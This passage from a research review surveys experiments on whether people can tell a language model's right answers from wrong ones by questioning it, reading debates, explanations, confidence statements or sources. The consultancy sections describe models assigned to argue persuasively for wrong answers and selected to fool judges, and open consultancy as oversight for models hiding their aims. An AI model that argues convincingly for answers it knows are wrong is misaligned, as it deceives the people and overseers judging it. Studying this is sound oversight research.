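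The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and gave them the strategies from Bowman's experiment, including using resets to cross-examine the model. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. A participant who always accepted those original answers would therefore have scored 75%.

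The extended paper is clear that participants chatted with a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, but it is inconsistent about which model scored 75% and wrote the arguments that some participants read. The main text says GPT-4, while the appendix says GPT-3.5. The appendix is probably right, because the discussion of the transcripts also attributes the original wrong answers to GPT-3.5. If the main text were right, participants would have questioned a different model from the one whose answers the study compares with theirs.

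Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below 75%. They would have done better by accepting the model's original answers, even though it readily answered their questions and they had a list of tested strategies.

Participants showed some discernment. Recchia and colleagues measured changes in confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds a person gives an answer. On average, participants moved towards the model's original answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.02). Most participants were still more confident in the model's wrong answers after questioning it than before.

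According to the published figures, the 192 participants gave 768 answers, and the model had originally been wrong on 192 of those questions. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of these, or about 38%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they also got about 473 of the other 576 right, so they rejected roughly 18% of the model's right answers. The rate at which they corrected wrong answers was therefore about twice the rate at which they rejected right ones, but it has to be more than three times as high to beat deference to a model that is right 75% of the time.

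These participants judged almost exactly as well as the imaginary Ben, with a d′ of about 0.6. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the study counted anyone who ended at exactly 50% as wrong.

### The 72 errors that people overcame

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong, along with the participants' notes.

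| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer, or both | 40 |
| The model argued for the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently chose the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

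In 20 cases, people were right because they believed the model. Its answer had changed, either because they worded the question differently or because language models' replies vary at random. These cases should be counted with the gains from asking better questions.

The 40 conversations in the first row, which account for 21% of the model's original errors, are the best direct evidence in this experiment that questioning can expose a wrong answer. But nobody sorted the roughly 100 conversations in which participants rejected a right answer, so the model may have contradicted itself nearly as often when it was right.

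Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model with consistent false beliefs or one that deceives skilfully. GPT-3.5's errors were easier to catch this way than such a model's would be.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 could use participants' methods on its own. They showed it one conversation from each person and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. They had promised some participants a bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the promise made no clear difference to how well people judged its answers. No conversation raised accuracy that much, though those of one participant who wrote at great length raised it from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the length simply gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer.

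No group in this experiment saw the model's answer without being able to ask about it, so the rise from 55% to 71% combines the effect of getting an answer with the effect of questioning it. The experiment can't show whether questioning helped. (In a second experiment by the same team, participants read a fixed answer and then researched it online, which tests a different kind of help.)

### Reading arguments for both answers

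Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who read them scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model, which scored 75%, but the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments on overall accuracy.

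The arguments seem to have helped only where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the difference was large. If that difference accounts for the whole gap between 69% and 73%, people would have overcome about 30% of the model's errors without the arguments and about 45% with them. Both groups would have rejected about 18% of its right answers. Even with the arguments, the ratio of errors overcome to right answers rejected would be about 2.5 (45% to 18%), which is too low to do better than accepting all the model's answers.

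This may reflect a general loss of trust in the model rather than better discernment. Going by their stated probabilities, participants who read the arguments moved towards the model's original answer less overall, by 1.07 rather than 1.60, and the gap between right and wrong answers did not grow significantly. People were already less sure of the model's wrong answers, so a general loss of confidence would have pushed more of those below 50%. For example, a drop of 15 percentage points changes the answer of someone who starts at 60%, but not of someone who starts at 90%.

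But the arguments also made participants' final probabilities less accurate. Confidently deferring to the model scores well on that measure when the model is right three times out of four.

### When the user's question spoils the answer

So far the comparison has been with the model's answers to complete, carefully worded questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, show how much accuracy drops when people have to ask the questions themselves. They recruited 650 people online for their main study and used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgments. Participants chatted with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. They couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to put it in their own words.

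The table gives percentages of right answers for participants who went straight to the chat. It has two figures for people alone, one for the group that used GPT-4o and one for the group that used Llama.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 / 81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 / 45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
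| College maths | 28 / 40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 / 46 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 / 79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o was much better than the participants at maths and physics. Using it improved their scores a great deal, but they still scored well below GPT-4o alone. They did better than GPT-4o only on the moral scenarios, where it had no advantage over them, and that difference could be due to chance. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone in maths and physics. They did far better than Llama on the moral scenarios, but they had been better than it to begin with.

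Some participants answered each question themselves before chatting with the model. Afterwards, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People who accepted everything from a mostly reliable model would also make far more corrections than new errors, so these figures alone don't show good judgment. In an earlier pilot, 63 of the 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one matched the model's answer.

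Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its own attempts but that participants using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, the model gave the right answer only 36% of the time. It gave a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or had left out a number that a maths problem needed. (GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.)

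Most of these failures therefore happened because participants never saw the answer the model would have given to the full question, not because they misjudged the replies they did see. Even someone who judged those replies perfectly could have gone wrong. The rule for beating deference assumes that the model's answers stay fixed while people decide whether to accept them. In a free conversation, the answers depend on the questions, so people can score lower than the model does alone just by asking badly.

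Questioning can also improve the answer. Participants sometimes reached the right answer on questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone. In almost half of the conversations where they did, the model had given the right answer, and in about 10% of them it started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. In others, the participant chose the right answer even though the model never gave it. This happened more often with Llama, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

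People don't necessarily question a model more when they need to. In Chang and colleagues' pilots, most participants found the college maths questions too hard and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion, so the researchers included fewer of those questions. In Bowman's experiment, by contrast, a few well-paid participants seem to have asked more about hard questions.

*ChatBench* built on an experiment that used only 30 MMLU questions and four early language models. Crowd workers scored 69% with the best of these models and 48% to 54% with the others. In a companion test with crosswords, users rated that same model as the most helpful, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. This suggests that users can't reliably judge whether a model has helped them.

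### Gains on questions the model gets wrong

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analysed the *ChatBench* data and found that people did better with a model even on questions it couldn't answer alone, so they must have been doing more than copying it. They also looked at an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that back-and-forth conversation produces real collaboration, which one-way advice doesn't.

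This is the closest these studies come to comparing questioning a model with only reading its answer, but the comparison isn't controlled. The two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and people were not randomly assigned to conversation or one-way advice.

The way Riedl and Weidmann score the models alone is also a problem. They put GPT-4o at 71% and Llama at 39%, and report that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Those scores match the averages Chang and colleagues found when the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. When the models could write out their reasoning, as they did in the chats, GPT-4o averaged about 87% and Llama about 64%. People working with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, which is better than GPT-4o did with single-letter replies but worse than it did when it could reason in writing.

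If the single-letter scores also determined which questions counted as unsolvable for the AI, some of the gain can be explained by the model solving those questions once it could write more than a single letter, and participants adopting its answers. One-way advice can't improve in this way, because the recommendation doesn't change. The contrast between the datasets may therefore show only that conversation gets better answers out of a model, not that it helps people recognise wrong ones.

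Riedl and Weidmann also scored participants' messages for signs that the participants were thinking about what information the model had and what they needed to tell it. People whose messages showed more of these signs got better replies and did better with the model, though they were no better at answering questions alone. The same person also tended to get better replies when their messages showed more of these signs.

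Tests with newer models suggest that people can still contribute. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) compares people with models from the Claude Sonnet and Gemini families, and finds that all eight of its datasets include some questions that people answered correctly and both models missed. But the contribution can be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI outscored people by 19 points on average across nine datasets. On the questions used to test assistance, people with the most helpful kind of assistance scored 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone.

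Knowing which questions call for human judgment is harder. The October study had each model answer five times and picked out the questions on which no more than three answers agreed. Among these questions on a test of cultural knowledge, people got 33 of the disputed cases right and Sonnet got 17. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, Sonnet got 17 right and people got 11. A user who asks a model the same question several times and gets different answers has good reason to doubt the model, but may still do worse by relying on their own judgment.

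## Experiments in which the model argues for an assigned answer

In the experiments with free questioning, the model was right on most questions, so participants could score well just by believing it. That strategy doesn't work in another kind of experiment, called consultancy. Experimenters take a question with two possible answers, pick one at random and tell an expert, who may be a person or a model, to argue for it. A judge who doesn't know the right answer questions the expert and then chooses an answer. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, but it resembles a lay user questioning a model more closely than debate does.

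### Why researchers assign the answer

A consultant who is right half the time earns a judge 50% for accepting everything, and also 50% for rejecting everything. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is

½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b).

A score above 50% therefore means that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With a consultant, Ann would score 50%, Ben 60% and Cara 75%, which matches their order of discernment, whereas with the 75% model Ann scored higher than Ben. The judge must know nothing about the subject, or the score will also reflect prior knowledge, so most of these experiments use questions about obscure short stories that only the experts can read.

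Assigning the answer makes these experiments less realistic in two ways. A judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has much more reason to be suspicious than someone using a model that is right 95% of the time. A consultant assigned a wrong answer also argues against the evidence on purpose, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong answer has usually made a mistake. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, defend consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

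Most of the trials with human judges date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much worse at arguing than current ones. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the reasons judges went wrong are still instructive.

### Arguments that nobody could question

The earliest of these trials gave judges written arguments and no chance to reply. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which hired writers argued for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long stories, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw short passages that the writers had selected, and some saw both the passages and the arguments. The selected passages made the judges more accurate, but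 adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals, because judges might need to see each side answer the other. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a larger group, now had up to five minutes. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the selected passages, 72.8% when they also read the opposing arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals as well. The differences were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the arguments helped.

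### Questioning an expert who may be lying

Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions or raise doubts after each round. The judge could then choose an answer or continue for a small points penalty. The experts were mostly members of New York University's debating team. The judges never saw the story, but an expert could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They started close to 50% sure in nearly every case, so almost all of the gain came from the exchange. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

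Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultancies were dishonest, judges must have accepted about 88% of honest consultants' answers to reach 74% accuracy overall, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges accepted 74% of right answers and only 13% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.8. Both values are far above the roughly 0.6 in Recchia's experiment, where people questioned GPT-3.5.

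One reason is that the judges could ask for quotations they knew were genuine. Another is that GPT-4 argued badly for answers the story contradicted, and Michael and colleagues suspect that judges could tell from its clumsy lies that it was defending the wrong answer. A model that has made an honest mistake gives no such signal. The higher figures therefore don't show that people would be better at catching a chatbot's ordinary errors.

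The judges were also poor at knowing when they had been fooled. Michael and colleagues scored them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A round of consultancy with a human expert raised the judge's score by only about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for a round of debate. After deductions for extra rounds, the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by declaring a 50% probability at the start and asking nothing.

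The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time. Every judge could ask questions, so the study can't show what effect the questions had.

### The same experts with and without the judge's questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, came closer to isolating that effect. They used the same kind of hidden stories and had GPT-4-Turbo play the experts. Twenty-one people, whom the researchers had trained and selected, made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Each protocol lasted three rounds and came in two versions:

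| | Judge only reads | Judge takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Nobody questions the debaters except each other | The human judge can question both debaters between rounds |
| Consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant | The human judge questions the consultant |

Debate therefore compares having questions from a judge with having none. Consultancy compares asking one's own questions with reading the replies to someone else's.

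In debate, judges were equally accurate with and without asking questions, at about 88%. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

In consultancy, accuracy was about 78%, with no significant difference between the two versions. Debate beat consultancy more clearly when judges only read (p = 0.001) than when they asked the questions (p = 0.048). Since debate accuracy was the same in both versions, people's own questions may have been slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo's, but the evidence for this is weak. The experiment had no consultancy without questions, so it can't show whether people judge better when they question a single model than when they just read its argument.

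The result for debate is also weaker evidence against questioning than it looks. With about 240 judgments in each version, the study could easily have missed a true gain of five percentage points. Debate accuracy also had little room to improve, because people who can read the whole story get about 89% of such hard questions right. But that figure is probably low for the questions Khan and colleagues selected, and pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%, so some of the remaining errors were avoidable.

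The questions may have been redundant, because each debater had already read the story and had good reason to attack the other's weak points. The researchers had also instructed the debaters to answer the judge in whatever way best supported their own side. The word limit was the same in both versions, so replying to the judge left a debater less room for new evidence.

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with models as judges, on 400 test questions. Adding judge questions written by GPT-4-Turbo lowered accuracy in debate for every judge model they tested. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran a small version with 40 test questions per protocol and got 82.5% accuracy without judge questions and 75% with them. The difference of three test questions could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction.

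Consultancy gave a more encouraging result. Khan and colleagues extended it to as many as six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo asking the questions and models judging, and accuracy rose as the rounds went on. Consultants became less convincing whether they were defending right or wrong answers. Since accuracy rose, the drop must have been larger for those defending wrong answers, so the judges became better at telling right from wrong as well as more sceptical. Each round also added new quotations from the story, which may have helped the judges identify wrong answers more than the questions did.

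### What the judges failed to ask

The table puts the main scores together, as percentages of right answers.

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
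| GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

(The 60% comes from a separate batch of questions, so the gains over it are approximate.)

Both teams read the transcripts in which human judges chose wrongly. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge never got the decisive evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found this in 52% of the mistakes and Khan and colleagues in 74%. The consultant would quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid the ones that refuted it, even when the judge asked for contrary evidence.

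An honest consultant would also have produced no contrary evidence, because there was none. Honest and dishonest consultants are about equally likely to reply "nothing in the story contradicts this", so the question had almost no expected information gain. A question about a particular scene or character would have been better, but the judge would have had to know that the scene or character existed to ask it.

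In debates, the judges' mistakes had different causes. The debater arguing for the right answer had overlooked the best quotation, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes in Khan's study and 46% in Michael's. In a third of the mistakes in Michael's study, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after switching to favour the other answer, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

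Debate also helped judges tell which of their own verdicts to trust. When Khan's judges only read the debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. At every confidence cut-off, verdicts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

### More persuasive consultants

Training a model on human approval in effect trains it to persuade. Khan and colleagues imitated this without training a model. They had a model write as many as 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model, without access to the story, rated most convincing.

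When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The selection improved consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, because their original training rewarded it, and so had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

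If this holds for people, a user who questions a single model will find its errors harder to spot as developers train it to be more convincing. The evidence from human judges is more limited but points in the same direction. Michael's judges scored 80% with GPT-4 as consultant and 74% with skilled human debaters in that role, who were much better liars, although that difference was not statistically significant either.

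### Letting the model choose

A more realistic design, open consultancy, lets the model argue for the answer it would have given anyway. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it for models that may be hiding their aims, and argued that it can work if developers train the models to be as convincing as possible. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it at Google DeepMind on nine tasks, with weaker models as judges. They note that Bowman's experiment was close to open consultancy, since its participants also questioned a model that chose its own answers.

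The judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their accuracy depended entirely on how often the consultant was right. Kenton and colleagues warn that training on such verdicts could amplify the model's mistakes.

They also tried open debate, in which one model argues for its preferred answer and another argues against it. Judges followed the first model's choice less often, doing slightly worse when it was right and much better when it was wrong. Whether this raises the overall score depends on how often the model is right, by the same rule that determines whether judges beat deference. But debate is a clear improvement for deciding which answers need checking.

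Assigning answers probably makes a model's errors look easier to detect than they are. When a model chooses a wrong answer itself, its reading of the evidence favours that answer, so it can argue for it about as well as for a right one. When researchers assign the wrong answer, the model often has to defend something it would have rejected, and its argument is noticeably weaker.

### How far results from model judges apply to people

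Model judges allow experiments on a scale that would be too expensive with people, but they are a poor substitute for human judges in consultancy. Khan's human judges scored 12 points higher than the model judges in debate and 24 points higher in consultancy, where the models scored barely above chance. The model judges tended to favour longer arguments, to change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and to be overconfident. The human judges were much less affected by the order of the answers, and they were underconfident in debates.

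Model judges can also be very easy to persuade. Fleming's judge accepted the consultant's answer in 39 of 40 cases where the answer was right and in 27 of 40 where it was wrong. It could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but it accepted so many wrong ones that its accuracy was only 65%.

Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, later reported that the team had given GPT-4 the transcripts from Michael's experiment. Its verdicts agreed with those of the human judges much more in debates than in consultancies. Results obtained with AI judges are therefore more likely to carry over to people for debate than for questioning a single model. The discouraging result on open consultancy in particular needs repeating with human judges, and Kenton and colleagues call for studies with people. In Recchia's experiment, where the model made its own errors instead of arguing for assigned wrong answers,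 people had a modest ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Does an opponent ask better questions than a lay judge?

The argument for debate is that an opponent knows what to ask. In the story experiments, the opposing debater has read the passage that the other side leaves out and can quote it, so the judge doesn't have to guess that it exists. This would explain why Michael's judges needed fewer rounds in debates than in consultancies (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0), and why adding the judge's questions to a debate made no difference.

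Part of the benefit, however, comes from just seeing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this effect from the rest of the benefit, using a model as the judge. In one condition, the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who could not respond to each other.

| | One consultant | Two consultants side by side | Debate |
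|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came from hearing the case for the other answer. On the harder questions, hearing that case accounted for a little over five of the nine points, and the chance to rebut the other side accounted for the rest. A chat user has no trained opponent but can still get the benefit of hearing both cases by asking for the best case for each answer in separate conversations.

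The main objection is that debate has mostly helped where the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge model answering alone only on the tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Khan and colleagues found similarly that when GPT-4 debated exam questions in front of a weaker model, the weaker model did no better than it had by itself.

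Genuine quotations may account for most of the benefit in the successful trials. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together, and most accurate with quotations alone. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that people benefited from the selected passages but not from the arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a text to check against, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it.

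In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to test debate on a real gap in expertise. Judges who couldn't program saw a short piece of code and an input, and had to choose which of two outputs it would produce. They heard either a debate between two models defending different outputs or a single "consultant" model arguing for an assigned one. They could also search the web, but visited fewer than one website per session on average. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. On easy problems, the models couldn't argue competently for the wrong output, so judges did well even with a single consultant. On harder problems, the models made too many mistakes whichever output they defended. The team did not count this as evidence against debate, because the test needed models that could mislead a layperson about code, which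 theirs couldn't do.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm views, instead of hidden stories. Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true. They then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, whom they could question, and judged the claim again. The models could cite reference sources, so the judges still had something like a text to rely on. Debate made the judges more accurate and did better than consultancy. One likely reason is that a single consultant argues for whichever answer it is assigned, so it persuades some people of the truth and talks others out of it.

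## Experiments on particular kinds of request

A person chatting with one model has no opposing debater to find its errors, but they can ask the model for an explanation, how confident it is, or a list of sources. They can also ask the question again from scratch, ask "Are you sure?", or ask what they should check. In most experiments on these requests, researchers show people replies prepared in advance, so that everyone judges the same text. These experiments can measure how a kind of reply affects people's judgment, but not whether people would have thought to ask for it.

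### An explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with an answer from an invented model named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, some included three links to sources, some included both, and some included neither.

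| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

d′ is calculated from the two acceptance rates and is negative when people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The change from the first row is therefore more informative than the values themselves.

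Explanations clearly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers in general. Acceptance rose by 11 points when the answer was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the explanations did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. They could write one down, although Theta never replied. After a wrong answer on its own, 65% of them wrote a question, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. The drop was about as large for right answers, so explanations discouraged questions about as much when people needed to ask them as when they didn't.

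In an older experiment, wrong explanations misled people more. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge claims that crowd workers had written to fool others. GPT-3.5 gave a verdict on each claim with a short explanation, and 78% of its verdicts were right. When the verdict was right, people who read the explanation judged the claim correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people who saw only the claim. When it was wrong, the figures were 35% and 49%. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 74% with explanations, but people would have scored 78% by copying every verdict. Each condition had only 16 people, so these figures are rough.

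An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. When Si's participants judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was also a contradiction.

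This safeguard is limited, since seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim's team also generated the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. As in consultancy, a model that has to defend an assigned answer may contradict itself more often than one that reached a wrong answer on its own.

### A statement of confidence

Language models often have better information about their own reliability than their explanations convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice exam questions, they took a model's confidence to be the probability it assigned internally to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chat users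 don't normally see these numbers.

Participants saw a question with the model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table compares how well their estimates and the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC (guessing gives 0.5).

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
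|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal numbers were quite informative about which were right. People also generally thought the answers were more reliable than they were. With GPT-3.5, their stated confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers on it.

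Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording with a further 179 people. They had the models state that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and give long reasons, short reasons or none. People took the hint, and trusted an answer less when the model sounded unsure. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave no reasons at all. (Both values are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of whether the answer was right.)

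Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that reports its confidence honestly by keeping only the cases where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. For all three models, people's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than their estimates with the usual explanations.

But participants' answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because they had no better answer to replace the model's. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who correctly suspects an answer to a four-option question still has to pick among the other three. The improvement would help a person decide which answers to take to an expert, but these participants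 had no expert to ask.

A user who asks "How confident are you?" may not get the same benefit. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written statements of confidence track accuracy less well than its internal probabilities do. They suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, since people tend to prefer long, assured explanations. Also, no one in the experiment talked to a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, because the researchers picked out the matching cases afterwards.

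### Sources and quotations

In Kim's experiment, adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. The difference between these effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation instead raised both rates.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people followed a link only about a quarter of the time when one was available. When they did, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6. Otherwise they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so they did not distinguish between the two. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway and also spent about twice as long on the question.

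The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links could do harm, because participants often took the mere presence of sources as a sign of credibility.

Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%. By these figures, accuracy is higher with sources alone only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. If the model is right more often than that, adding the explanation improves accuracy because people accept more answers, even though they catch fewer errors.

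Si and colleagues gave another group ten Wikipedia passages instead of the explanation. Its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73%, but it did better on claims the model had got wrong (54% correct, compared with 35% for people who read the explanation) and worse on claims the model had judged correctly (79% compared with 87%). Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took one. A group given both did no better overall than one would expect from copying the model's answers.

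Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out which parts of an AI's research help people most. The difficulty, as Bridgers (2024) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, is that an assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate, in the cases it gets wrong, than they would be alone. Her team had built an assistant that checks a sentence by searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The team could show people any part of this output and hide the rest.

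*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which online workers judged whether sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web. The analysis covers the 280 sentences on which an AI assistant was least sure of its verdict. Ten separate groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of the assistant's output, or none of it. The table compares some of these groups with the group that had no help from the assistant.

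| What people saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Opposing cases for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

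Quotations without a verdict raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the assistant was right, and left it about the same when the assistant was wrong (64%, against 62% without help). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when it was right, but people also accepted enough of its mistakes to cancel the gain. The opposing cases had little effect, perhaps because people skipped the text, which was twice as long as in any other version.

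The confidence score did surprisingly little to protect people from wrong verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with the score were still less accurate than unaided people, even though the score was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences and the screen labelled it as a percentage that people could read as the chance of a correct verdict.

The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, and people working alone did better, so they don't test a strong model. The benefit of quotations also faded with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without it.

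Even so, all three experiments suggest that people judge better when they get material they can check for themselves, and that the benefit shrinks when the model's conclusion comes with it. Parrish's judges fit this pattern, since they gained from selected passages but not from arguments. Bowman's participants got checkable material themselves when they asked for a quotation and searched the story for it.

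### A second independent answer

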